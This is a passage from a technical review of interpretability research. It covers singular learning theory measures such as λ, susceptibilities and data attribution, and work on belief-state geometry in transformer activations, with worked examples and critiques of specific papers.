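Skalse concluded that the theory can't explain why neural networks generalise, because the explanation must depend on how parameters map to functions. Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that λ already takes this map into account. Watanabe had proved that the expected KL divergence between the truth and a Bayesian learner's predictions is about λ/n when the number of data points, n, is large. This result connects λ to generalisation, but it doesn't explain why λ should be low for the functions people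 care about.

According to Murfet, the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalise, but is far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. Murfet conceded that some popular accounts had blurred this distinction, and saw more promise in using the theory to study phase transitions and emerging structure.

Another commenter suggested a possible link. If a narrow network could have produced the data, a wider one has spare units that can vary freely, which lowers λ. Wide networks would then favour functions that small networks can compute. Skalse answered that this explains generalisation only if the real world resembles a small network. Nobody has shown that it does, so this explanation also needs a theory of natural data.

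### From posteriors to gradient descent

The free energy formula describes a Bayesian posterior, but networks are trained by gradient descent. Murfet thought the gap between the two was probably even larger than Skalse did. A posterior moves from one solution to another as the amount of data grows, whereas a grokking network does so during training on a fixed dataset. The long delay before grokking, and the 332 of Lakkapragada's runs that did not grok, show that the path training takes matters as well as the solution it reaches. Cullen and colleagues therefore use λ only to identify which solution a Bayesian would prefer, and study the timing experimentally.

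There is some evidence that Bayesian inference and gradient descent are connected. Hoogland and colleagues note that in small autoencoders, both switch abruptly between ways of encoding the data, and λ changes abruptly at the same points. The noise from small batches also makes gradient descent behave somewhat like Langevin sampling.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, model the late stage of training as diffusion through a porous material, where the shape of the pores determines which regions are easy to reach. They find that, with reasonable settings, if gradient descent settles into a stable local distribution, it is effectively a flattened posterior adjusted for how accessible each region is. This is the most direct link so far between gradient descent and the Bayesian posterior, but it covers only plain gradient descent with small batches. Developers usually train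 language models with Adam, and often stop long before the parameters settle into a stable distribution.

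## Linking data to the parts of a network

An attention head can have a higher λ on computer code than on ordinary text. Susceptibilities, which Garrett Baker and colleagues introduced in 2025, allow similar comparisons for single tokens. They estimate how a part of a network would respond if the training data contained slightly more of one token in one context. The name comes from physics, where a susceptibility measures, for example, how strongly a material magnetises in a weak magnetic field.

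### One token and one attention head

The calculation relies on the same random sampling around the trained weights as the estimate of λ. In each draw, φ is the rise in the network's average loss L when only the weights of one component, such as an attention head, have changed. The loss on the chosen token is ℓ. The susceptibility is minus the covariance of two quantities across the draws:

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

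Suppose there are only two draws, equally likely. L is 3.00 in the first draw, as in the trained network, and 3.02 in the second. A text has already mentioned Harry Potter, and when "Harry" appears again, the loss on "Potter" is 1.0 in the first draw and 1.5 in the second. The covariance is 0.01 × 0.24, so χ is −0.0024. If the loss on some other token is 2.0 in both draws, its χ is +0.0001.

A negative value means that changes to the head that raise the average loss tend to raise the loss on this token even more. More such tokens in the data would make those changes less probable under the posterior and lower the expected φ. A positive value means that under such changes, the token's loss tends to rise by less than the average loss, or to fall. More of these tokens would make the changes more probable and raise the expected φ.

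The covariance predicts a response because increasing the token's share of the data by a small amount h multiplies the posterior probability of each draw by about e^(−nβh(ℓ − L)), apart from rescaling. One set of draws therefore gives the susceptibilities of many tokens without retraining the network. The prediction is reliable only for small changes.

### Kinds of text and parts of the model

Researchers collect the susceptibilities in a table with a row for each component and a column for each token in its context. Singular value decomposition splits the table into modes. Each mode consists of a pattern over the columns, a pattern over the rows, and a strength that says how tightly the two go together. Here is a tiny invented example:

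| | Repeated names | Word endings |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Head 2 | −1 | −3 |

The first mode has strength 4 and is the same for both heads and both kinds of text. The second has strength 2 and contrasts head 1 with head 2 and repeated names with word endings, so it shows which head goes with which kind of text.

Something similar happens in the small language model, with 3 million parameters and 16 heads, whose training stages Hoogland and colleagues had studied. The second mode pairs a contrast in the data, between repeated phrases and word endings, with a contrast in the network, between the induction circuit and the other heads. The pairing comes from the mathematics, but a person has to recognise what each side represents.

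Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, looked for finer clusters in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, linked each token to others with similar susceptibilities, and found 510 clusters with many links inside and few to the outside. The clusters reflect what a token does as well as which token it is. For example, asterisks that mean multiplication fall into different clusters from asterisks that mark italics, while "will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster.

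About half of the clusters (259) matched features from sparse autoencoders, a separate technique that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Those features came from a larger model, Pythia-70M, so a perfect match was unlikely.

Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters by applying the same decomposition to language, represented as a table of the probabilities of each next token in each context. On this explanation, tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should have similar susceptibilities. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so this remains a hypothesis until there is a better theory of natural data.

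The clusters from Pythia-14M stayed coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but a new search in the larger models found only 241 to 358 clusters. Larger models have presumably learned more patterns, so the method is probably losing resolution. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling becomes harder and distances become noisier as the number of dimensions grows.

The results also illustrate the complexity claim. A short formula finds the clusters, but they cover months and seasons, the minutes in timestamps, and the ends of HTML tags, even though the model is tiny by current standards.

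### Choosing data to produce a structure

If susceptibilities predict how a change in the data will affect the components, the same table can be used in reverse. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, write the two directions as

change in components = χ × change in data

change in data = χ⁺ × wanted change in components

where χ⁺, the pseudo-inverse, gives the smallest change in the data that would do the job. In the invented table, suppose someone wants to raise φ by 1 for head 1 and lower it by 1 for head 2. The answer, ignoring units, is half a unit less of repeated names and half a unit more of word endings. Weak modes need larger changes, because the method divides by their strength.

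Wang and Murfet first tried this on the induction circuit. They retrained the 3-million-parameter model, multiplying the weight of the tokens most strongly tied to the circuit by 0, 1, 2 or 4. When the multiplier was 0, induction heads hardly formed. When it was 4, they formed earlier, and there were often three instead of the usual one or two. Wang and Murfet chose the tokens by measurement, although anyone who understood induction could have guessed that removing repeated phrases would prevent it.

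Their second experiment provides stronger evidence. They trained small transformers to judge whether brackets were correctly nested, as in (()). The training data contained no sequences like ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not nested, so a network could score perfectly on it either by checking the nesting or just by counting brackets. When two solutions have equal loss, the posterior favours the one with the lower λ, so Wang and Murfet looked for examples that would raise λ for one solution and not the other.

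They trained 100 networks on each dataset and tested them on the missing sequences. A network scores near 1 if it checks nesting and near 0 if it counts. The average score was 0.31 with the original data. Adding sequences that were nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end reduced it to 0.004, and all 100 networks learned to count. Adding a different kind of near miss raised the average to 0.50.

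The second intervention worked, but it lowered λ for both solutions, and more for nesting, when it was supposed to raise λ for counting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear prediction to be accurate. They also needed trained examples of both solutions to choose the data, and a developer worried about an unknown solution would not have those examples.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) moved to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model scores answers so that developers can train another model to produce better ones, and it tends to prefer long and heavily formatted answers. The researchers computed a weight for each of 74,508 training pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and retrained the model. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on "hard" comparisons, where the worse answer has the showier style,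 but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on "easy" ones, where style favours the better answer. The model relied less on style, but its overall accuracy barely changed.

As a serious side effect, accuracy on easy comparisons about requests that a model should answer fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced most of the damage to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed this with a further experiment. With a more detailed target, overall accuracy rose by 1.7 points, though the gain on the hard comparisons shrank to 10.2 points. The weights also worked on models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters from the same family, so they probably reflect something about the data and not just about one network.

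Wang and colleagues cite the bitter lesson in support of their method, because the method uses a measurement that scales, rather than human judgement, to decide which pairs to discard. But they still chose the target themselves, and tuned it on the same benchmark they used to report their main result.

### Tracing behaviour to training examples

In the reward model, φ was the loss on part of a benchmark, so the researchers were steering behaviour rather than a known internal structure. This makes patterning similar to data attribution, which tries to identify the training examples responsible for what a model does.

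The classical tool is the influence function. It estimates how the loss on a test example would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. The calculation requires the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of all the second derivatives of the loss. In a singular model, some directions have no curvature, so the inverse doesn't exist, and practical methods must approximate or modify the Hessian. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace it with a covariance:

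influence of example i on example j = −Cov(loss on i, loss on j)

The draws again come from a posterior around the trained weights. For regular models with plenty of data, this agrees with the classical formula to leading order.

The best test of such a method is to retrain the network on random subsets of the data and check how well the method predicted the resulting losses. On an image classifier with 2 million parameters, the Bayesian version did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation of the classical formula, but EK-FAC was five times faster. On Pythia-14M, the average correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.22 for EK-FAC and 0.11 for the Bayesian version, even after a wide search for good sampler settings for the latter. Comparing gradients without using a Hessian scored 0.20.

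The Bayesian method's speed advantage appears in larger models. On the largest Pythia models tested, of up to 2.8 billion parameters, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC for a small set of queries. It can also link individual tokens, such as "She" with the French "elle" and "3" with "three". But retraining models of that size would have taken too much compute, so Kreer and colleagues have evidence of the method's accuracy only in small models.

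EK-FAC is also an imperfect benchmark. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three standard classical methods by training language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact, then checking whether the methods identified those sentences. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average, but did not always contain the construction or fact.

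### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

By 2026, researchers had applied singular learning theory to language models with several billion parameters. Nobody had independently identified a mechanism in any of these models, so nobody could check whether the measurements pointed to the right components. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) supplied such a mechanism for Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model with 154 public checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training).

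The task was to predict the next closing bracket in nested strings such as ( [ ] ). A program can do this with a stack, a list of the brackets still open, so the researchers knew what the network should track. With four types of bracket, Pythia-1B gave the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which were usually legal too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

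Each of the model's 16 layers has eight attention heads and one MLP, which processes each position separately, making 144 components in all. Ji and colleagues set the output of each component to zero and measured how the predictions changed. From this and other interventions, they identified a circuit of 26 components. Its five stages encode the token, update the stack, read the type of bracket needed, turn that into a closing bracket and adjust the final prediction. Removing the stack information from the components that write it cut accuracy on new strings from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random information of the same dimension left accuracy at about 60%. This is strong evidence that the network uses something like a stack.

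### Where the sampler goes

An estimate of λ is supposed to describe the neighbourhood of the trained weights. Ji and colleagues counted weights as inside that neighbourhood only if the network's predictions on the task stayed almost the same and its accuracy changed by at most two percentage points. They then ran the usual sampler with its reference software's settings on five components and on the full model, at four checkpoints and with two step sizes. None of the 48 runs ended inside the neighbourhood. The typical weight had moved by about three times its own size with the smaller step and about seven times with the larger.

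The random noise in the sampler caused most of this movement. After 160 steps of size 0.00001, noise alone shifted each weight by about √(160 × 0.00001) = 0.04, which is larger than a typical weight. The loss gradient moved the weights hundreds of times less than the noise did at each step, but its effect added up and in effect trained the model a little further on the test strings. At the smaller step size, the average loss usually fell below its starting value, giving a negative estimate of λ.

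In an earlier sweep with much weaker attraction to the trained weights, the full model's loss on closing brackets rose from 1.4 to 10.6. Guessing uniformly among all 50,304 tokens would give a loss of 10.8, so the sampler was measuring a network that had lost nearly all its ability to predict closing brackets.

A stronger spring doesn't solve the problem, because holding the weights inside the region takes a spring about 7,000 times as stiff as the software's setting, and at that stiffness the loss no longer affects where the sampler goes. Ji and colleagues therefore discarded draws that left the region. Their finding means that researchers should check how far a sampler travels before they call its result local. It does not automatically discredit earlier work, which used various settings. On Pythia-14M, for instance, Kreer and colleagues used a spring 500 times as stiff as the software's.

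### Ordinary curvature

Once the draws stay close to the trained weights, it is fair to ask whether singular learning theory adds anything to Fisher information. This is an older, standard quantity that measures how sharply a network's predictions change as its weights move. For small movements, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions rises like a parabola in each direction, and Fisher information gives the curvature μ of each parabola. If the parabolas were the whole story, the estimate of λ would be

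½ × the sum over all directions of sμ/(1 + sμ)

where s depends on the sampler's temperature and on how far it may roam. With s = 1,000, a direction with curvature 1 adds almost 0.5 to the estimate, one with curvature 0.001 adds 0.25, and one with curvature 0.00001 adds only 0.005. A large s turns the estimate into a count of the directions that the data constrain.

In Pythia-1B, the parabolas accounted for nearly all of the estimate. At s = 10,000, the next term in the expansion typically contributed 0.03%. The estimate also did not level off as s increased, because the curvatures decline without a gap. Raising s from 10,000 to a million multiplied the estimate by about 16. This supports Vaintrob's objection that real networks have no natural cutoff between constrained and free directions.

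Ji and colleagues did find effects beyond curvature when they disturbed two components together. The correlation between these effects and the corresponding interactions when both components were removed was about 0.15 for pairs within the circuit and 0.05 for other pairs, a small but real difference.

### A trend that the whole model shares

Ji and colleagues then followed all 144 components through training. For each one, they compared changes in total Fisher information between checkpoints with changes in the effect of removing the component. They adjusted for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The median partial rank correlation was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97% of the components.

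However, most of this agreement is not specific to individual components. When the researchers replaced each component's own removal effect with the median effect across the whole model, the correlation was still 0.50, and when they used the effect of another component picked at random, it was 0.26. Total Fisher information is therefore a reasonable guide to when the components' effects are changing, but a poor one to which component is responsible.

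Two other measurements were more specific. One is how much the predictions change when a component's output is scaled up or down slightly. Changes in this measurement had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the effect of removing the component, which is less surprising given that removal scales the same output to zero. The other is the number of constrained directions, which is the measurement closest to λ itself. Its correlation was 0.47 for the 118 components outside the bracket circuit, but only 0.09 for the 26 inside it.

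The low figure is expected because λ counts constrained directions and doesn't measure sharpness. As the circuit developed, its components mostly gained influence along directions that the data already constrained, so λ hardly changed. This is a serious drawback for anyone who hopes to detect a forming capability by tracking λ, since the signal was weakest in the components that produce the capability.

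Measuring components one at a time can also miss what they do together. The summed Fisher information of the eight heads in the first layer had a correlation of 0.71 with the sum of their separate effects, but only 0.03 with the effect of removing all eight at once.

On the artificial strings, the estimates of λ at the final checkpoint ranked the components much as removing them did, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, where nobody had identified a circuit, the correlation was only 0.16. Measuring the weights in different units and over a different range raised the correlations to 0.86 and 0.56. The exact λ doesn't depend on the choice of units, but the practical estimate does, so the agreement depends partly on which units the experimenter chooses.

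The method is repeatable and largely automatic. It produced measurements for 22,176 combinations of component and checkpoint, and a second batch of strings gave nearly the same curves for the 33 components retested. But the measurements don't show what computation is behind a change. Ji and colleagues could connect the curves to bracket matching because they had already worked out the circuit by hand, for one task in one model.

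## Belief states inside transformers

Ji and colleagues knew in advance what Pythia-1B would have to track to close nested brackets. Computational mechanics provides a way to work out what a predictor must track for any random process, and how similar any two situations are for prediction. These similarities define a geometry that researchers can look for in a network's activations.

### Updating a belief

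The theory usually represents the source of the data as a hidden Markov model, the type of model that won the speech recognition contest Sutton describes. At each step, the model emits a symbol and moves to a hidden state, possibly the same one. An observer who knows the model's probabilities but sees only the symbols can't be sure which state the model is in. The observer's belief state, or belief for short, lists the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far.

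Suppose there are two hidden states. State A emits 0 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2. State B emits 0 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7. After each symbol, the process stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. Multiplying these numbers gives the probability of each combination of symbol and move:

| | Emit 0, then A | Emit 0, then B | Emit 1, then A | Emit 1, then B |
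|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| From B | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.63 |

The two columns for a symbol form its transition matrix T. To update a belief, the observer multiplies it by the matrix for the symbol that appeared, and then divides by the total so that the probabilities sum to one:

new belief = (old belief × T) ÷ (sum of the entries of old belief × T)

Starting from 0.5 for each state, a 0 gives

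A: 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.375

B: 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.175

The total, 0.55, is the probability the observer had assigned to seeing a 0. Dividing by it gives A a probability of 0.682 and B 0.318. If the next symbol is a 1, the two entries are 0.145 and 0.214, and the probability of A drops to 0.40. The same symbols in the opposite order would leave the probability of A at 0.51, because recent symbols carry more information about the present state.

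A long run of 0s pushes the probability of A towards 0.85 but never past it, because the process may always have just switched. A long run of 1s pushes it towards 0.13. From an even start, every belief the observer can reach lies on a line between those values. With three hidden states, a belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. With more states, it is a point in a simplex, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a triangle. The process alone determines which points in the simplex an observer can reach.

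### Equal forecasts and different futures

In the two-state example, anyone who knows the probability of the next symbol can work out the belief. Shai and colleagues give an example where this fails, a process that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point and sees 01 knows that the random bit is next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. An observer who sees 10 can't tell whether the 1 or the 0 was the random bit, so the next symbol is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both observers assign the same probabilities to the next symbol, but they have different beliefs about which step comes next.

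Both observers give the next symbol a 50% chance of being 0. For the symbol after that, the first observer is certain of a 0, while the second gives a 0 only a 25% chance. Somebody who remembered only the 50% forecast would soon make worse predictions than necessary.

A perfect predictor therefore needs both a model of how the data arise and a way to infer which hidden state the process is in, which can be much harder. A process with five hidden states can lead to 36 different beliefs about the current state, and a process with three can lead to infinitely many.

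### The fractal in the residual stream

Shai and colleagues' main experiment used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. In one version, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. It then emits the token matched to the new state with probability 0.6 and each of the other two with probability 0.2. The reachable beliefs form a fractal.

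Wentworth and Lorell explain why the beliefs form a fractal in *Why Would Belief States Have a Fractal Structure*. Each token applies one of three functions to the current belief, and each function squeezes the triangle into a smaller, distorted copy near one corner. The complete set of beliefs therefore consists of three smaller, distorted copies of itself, each of which consists of three still smaller copies, and so on. The Sierpinski triangle, a well-known fractal, has a similar structure, and you can draw it by starting from a point and repeatedly applying one of three functions, picked at random each time.

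Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict Mess3's tokens, without showing it the hidden states. They recorded the 64 numbers in the residual stream after the last layer, for every possible input, and calculated the correct belief for each. Then they used linear regression to fit

belief ≈ W × activations + c

where W and c are the same for every input. When they plotted the right-hand side, the predicted fractal appeared, though somewhat blurred.

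A regression with 64 inputs might produce an attractive picture from almost any data, so the paper reports controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when the map was fitted to 20% of the data and used to plot the other 80%. When the beliefs were shuffled, so that each activation was paired with the wrong belief, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

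These controls show that the map is real, but Mess3 has a weakness as a test. In the version above, a process in a given state emits that state's favourite token next with probability 0.48, and each of the other tokens with probability 0.26. It follows that

belief in a state = (forecast for its favourite token − 0.26) ÷ 0.22

A network that represented only its next-token forecasts in a suitable form would therefore show the same fractal.

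A second process, RRXOR, avoids this problem. It emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Many of the 36 possible beliefs about its state give the same forecast for the next bit. Shai and colleagues found that distances between the correct beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between beliefs in the network's representation, while distances between next-token forecasts accounted for 31%. This is much better evidence than the fractal is that the network represents something about the more distant future.

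The researchers found the RRXOR beliefs, however, only when they combined the activations from all the layers. This is compatible with the theory, because the last layer can discard any distinction that doesn't affect the next token.

### How attention updates a belief

The update rule takes one token at a time and needs the previous belief at each step, whereas a transformer processes all its input tokens in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) investigated how a one-layer transformer computes beliefs despite this difference.

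An attention head can only add up contributions from earlier positions, each of which depends on the token there. Its closest approximation to the update rule starts from the belief before any tokens and adds a separate correction for each token, equal to the change in belief that the token would produce by itself. In Mess3, the size of the correction is multiplied by 1 − 3x for every step into the past, where x is the probability of moving to a particular other state. With x = 0.15, the factor is 0.55. For the tokens 0 and then 1, the sum is as follows, with each state numbered after the token it is most likely to emit.

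| | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any tokens | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Correction for the latest token, 1 | −0.133 | +0.267 | −0.133 |
| Correction for the earlier token, 0, after shrinking | +0.147 | −0.073 | −0.073 |
| Sum | 0.347 | 0.527 | 0.127 |
| Exact belief | 0.316 | 0.513 | 0.171 |

The sum only approximates the exact belief, because the corrections ignore interactions between tokens. The sums for all possible inputs form a different fractal from the exact beliefs. Piotrowski and colleagues found this fractal in the residual stream just after the attention head. The next part of the layer, which works on each position separately, then warped it into the fractal of exact beliefs.

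The theory also correctly predicted the head's behaviour. The head's attention to earlier tokens fell by roughly the predicted factor at each step, almost regardless of what the tokens were, and its contributions for the three tokens pointed towards the corners of a triangle.

When x is above 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative, so a token's correction should change sign at every step. One head can't do this because attention weights can't be negative. Piotrowski and colleagues observed that a one-head transformer predicted worse when x was above 1/3 and represented the beliefs incompletely. A two-head transformer solved the problem by using one head for positive corrections and the other for negative ones. The theory therefore predicted which parts a network would need to compute beliefs, whereas a fitted map shows only that information about them is present.

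The sums match the activations less closely when tokens are very informative about the state, and nobody has fully described the warping. But the learned procedure seems to be more than memorisation. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), a transformer with 2.68 million parameters learned to track hidden Markov models, and its uncertainty stayed close to that of exact Bayesian updating on sequences 2.5 times as long as those in training.

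### Beliefs without hidden states

The data determine the probability of every possible future after every possible past. The natural belief is the shortest list of numbers from which one can calculate all these probabilities, and the numbers in the list need not be probabilities themselves. Looking instead for beliefs about the hidden states of one hidden Markov model may seem arbitrary, because infinitely many such models can generate the same data.

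*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) tests this idea on processes that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate. One of them, the Bloch Walk, can be generated with a single quantum bit, and a belief about it is a point in a disc instead of a triangle. Another, the Moon process, can't be generated by any finite quantum system, but a short list of numbers is still enough to predict it. The same update rule applies to both processes if the matrices may contain numbers that are not probabilities.

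Transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, both learned the predicted shapes, while untrained networks fitted them poorly. The networks ran on ordinary computers, and "quantum" refers only to the mathematics used to describe the beliefs. The result matters because the geometry doesn't depend on a theorist's choice of hidden states. It also suggests that different architectures learn the same geometry when trained to predict the same process.

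### Several sources and several factors

Text comes from many sources, so a predictor also has to infer which kind of text it is reading. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) argues that this inference explains in-context learning, in which a model's predictions improve over the course of a text although its parameters stay fixed.

Simplex (2025) illustrates the idea with 29 coins, whose chances of landing heads run from 1/30 to 29/30. An observer who doesn't know which coin is in use starts by forecasting 50% heads. If the coin is in fact fair, the expected loss on the first toss is 1 bit, the lowest possible. After one head, the observer suspects a biased coin and forecasts 66% heads, so the expected loss on the second toss rises to 1.07 bits. It falls back to 1 only after many more tosses. The loss of transformers trained on all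 the coins also rose and then fell over successive tosses. How well a network does on one task therefore depends on the other tasks in its training data.

If a process has 20 independent parts with three hidden states each, there are about 3.5 billion combinations of states, and a belief over all of them has nearly as many dimensions. Keeping a separate belief about each part takes only 40 dimensions. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested which kind of belief a transformer learns in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They ran three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks side by side and gave each combination of outputs its own token, so the 432 tokens themselves did not reveal that there were five parts.

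A joint belief would need 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs would need 10 in total. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, and the five beliefs occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces. A network with 480 dimensions, more than enough for the joint belief, gave similar results.

The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are random, and this uncertainty links the beliefs about the five parts, so keeping them separate loses information. The networks still used about 10 dimensions at first. With a lot of noise, they later used more, which suggests that training tends to find separate beliefs first even when joint ones would predict better.

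Part of this may have a simpler explanation. In these processes, each part's belief corresponds exactly to the forecast for that part's next output. A transformer's last step adds contributions to the logarithms of the token probabilities. Adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities, which is how independent forecasts combine. A network that represented only its next-token forecasts would therefore also benefit from keeping the parts separate. An experiment with several RRXOR-like parts would better test whether beliefs about the distant future separate in the same way.

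### Whether good predictors must encode beliefs

Not all of these results were inevitable, because a transformer can predict well without always encoding the correct beliefs. A recurrent network that predicts well must encode them, since it reads each token once and has to store whatever it will need later, but a transformer can go back to the earlier tokens. In the process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit, a transformer that has just read 01 or 10 can output 50% in both cases and distinguish them when the next token arrives.

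Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Belief State Transformer* that even a perfect next-token predictor need not have a full belief state in the vector it predicts from. The absence of the RRXOR network's beliefs from its last layer is consistent with this result.

Ordinary training can also miss information a network needs. Hu and colleagues gave transformers a map of several paths from a starting point and asked for the path to a particular goal. Beyond the first step, each path had only one way forward, so the networks learned to guess the first step and copy the rest from the map. With five paths, they were right at most 20% of the time. A version that also learned to predict text backwards from its end solved the problem.

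*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) proposes another addition to training, in which the network must predict its own next internal state. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) adopts this method because a transformer can look back at what it has read and so has no inherent pressure to compress it. The need for such methods suggests that next-token prediction does not guarantee compact beliefs.

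The claim is trivially true if "encodes" only means that the belief can be calculated from the text, since a belief is a function of the tokens. Recovering the belief with a linear map is a stronger test. A linear map can only weight and add the numbers it receives, so if it succeeds, the network must already have done most of the non-linear calculation. In Mess3, though, adding up separate corrections for the raw tokens gets fairly close to the exact belief, so a rough match shows little without comparisons such as those with untrained networks.

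Transformers don't have to encode beliefs linearly either. Shai and colleagues cite one with hand-chosen weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without doing so. In Mess3, the output step doesn't require a linear encoding of beliefs, because it needs the logarithms of the token probabilities in linear form, while the beliefs are linear in the probabilities themselves. Over a narrow range of probabilities, however, the logarithm is nearly linear, so the difference is small.

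Each part of a transformer reads the residual stream through a linear map, so later layers can use a linearly encoded belief immediately. Researchers can also read it with a linear map. But a readable belief may still play no part in the network's predictions. Shai and colleagues said they had not tested whether their network used the beliefs for Bayesian updating. Piotrowski and colleagues partly addressed this question, but only for Mess3.

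### Data made to fit the theory

A more serious objection is that the researchers chose data with the structure they hoped to find. Wentworth and Lorell point out that the fractal is "baked into" any roughly Bayesian system that tracks Mess3, so finding it is evidence only that the network encodes three probabilities linearly. The experiments aren't circular, since the networks could have failed to encode the probabilities this way. But the experiments can't show that beliefs of this kind are important in natural language.

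The theory formally covers language, because a hidden Markov model with infinitely many states can represent any source of text, but nobody can write those states down. The complexity that Sutton warned about remains in the process that generates the text. Shai and colleagues note that the belief simplex for natural language would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network would have to compress it. It could, for example, keep separate beliefs about separate parts of the process.

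In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) sought a compromise between artificial and natural data. While the language model Gemma-2-2B wrote ordinary-looking text, Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. The direction followed a hidden Markov chain arranged in a ring. At each token, the direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours on the ring. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on 400,000 of these documents and compared its activations with the beliefs of an ideal observer who knew the whole set-up.

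A linear map from the best layer accounted for 49% of the variation in the ideal beliefs. It identified the current direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer. For a control network, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, the figure for variation was still 41% on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore required only recognising the flavour of the recent text, not learning the ring. At most the remaining eight percentage points reflect knowledge of how the hidden state moves.

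The ring also affected how the network arranged the eight directions. In the first analysis, their average activations formed a circle in the right order, but Jerpelea realised this could be an artefact, because activations just after a move may still reflect the previous direction, which is always a neighbour. When the analysis used only the text before the first move, the circle disappeared from the two main dimensions. A search of the other dimensions found a plane where a circle in the true order fitted better than one in any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In the control networks, the true order did not stand out from the others.

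This shows that a transformer can pick up a planted hidden variable among everything else in realistic text. Jerpelea concedes that the original objection still applies, since the variable was artificial. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies existing language models without planting anything, and finds that their beliefs lie on curved surfaces in activation space. The curvature suggests that a single linear map won't always be enough to read a belief. The paper's experiments cover only sequences of numbers.

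### A search in Gemma-2-9B

Wentworth and Lorell hoped to run the original experiment in reverse. Researchers would start with a network trained on real data, find sets of activations with the right geometry, and work out which hidden variables the network tracks. They expected this to be hard because even the Mess3 fractal was very noisy.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this kind of search in Gemma-2-9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters. Levinson took 16,384 features that a sparse autoencoder had found in one layer, grouped those that pointed in related directions, and looked for groups whose combined activity filled a triangle or a larger simplex. This produced 13 candidates. The method had recovered all five known belief geometries in a toy transformer, though with varying accuracy.

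A group of features can fill a triangle without representing a belief, for example if each feature covers a different region. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the simplex predicted the next token better than the best single feature in the group did. Three candidates passed near the corners of the simplex and four passed in the interior. Two passed in both places, so five passed at least once.

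For comparison, Levinson grouped features at random and kept the three groups that met the same geometric criteria. None of the three passed the interior test, according to both the text and the results table, which lists p = 1.00 for each. According to the table's caption, one did pass, but this is probably an error.

Even so, five passes out of 13 against none out of three is weak evidence. If the five passes had fallen at random among the 16 groups, the three random groups would have had no passes about 29% of the time. The random groups were also larger, with 17 to 51 features instead of 4 to 26, so their best single feature came from a larger pool and was harder to beat.

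Levinson also pushed the model's activations towards each corner of a simplex and had another language model judge whether the text changed as expected. A group that had passed the test near the corners scored highest, at 0.419. Its three corners seem to correspond to writing in the third, first and second person. One of the random groups scored 0.358, higher than every candidate except the top one, so the steering results support at most one of the 13 candidates.

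That candidate has problems too, since the judge could hardly recognise its second-person corner even in unsteered text. In the interior of the triangle, where an uncertain belief would lie, position had no predictive value, and the best single feature predicted better. The group may be little more than a switch between first and third person. Another candidate had the clearest success on both predictive tests, but nobody can say what its corners represent.

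Levinson calls the findings preliminary and says the main obstacle is a lack of suitable data. In the toy experiments, researchers could calculate the correct belief for every input and compare it with the network's activations. No dataset yet provides correct beliefs about properties of a text such as its formality or grammatical person.

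## Natural latents

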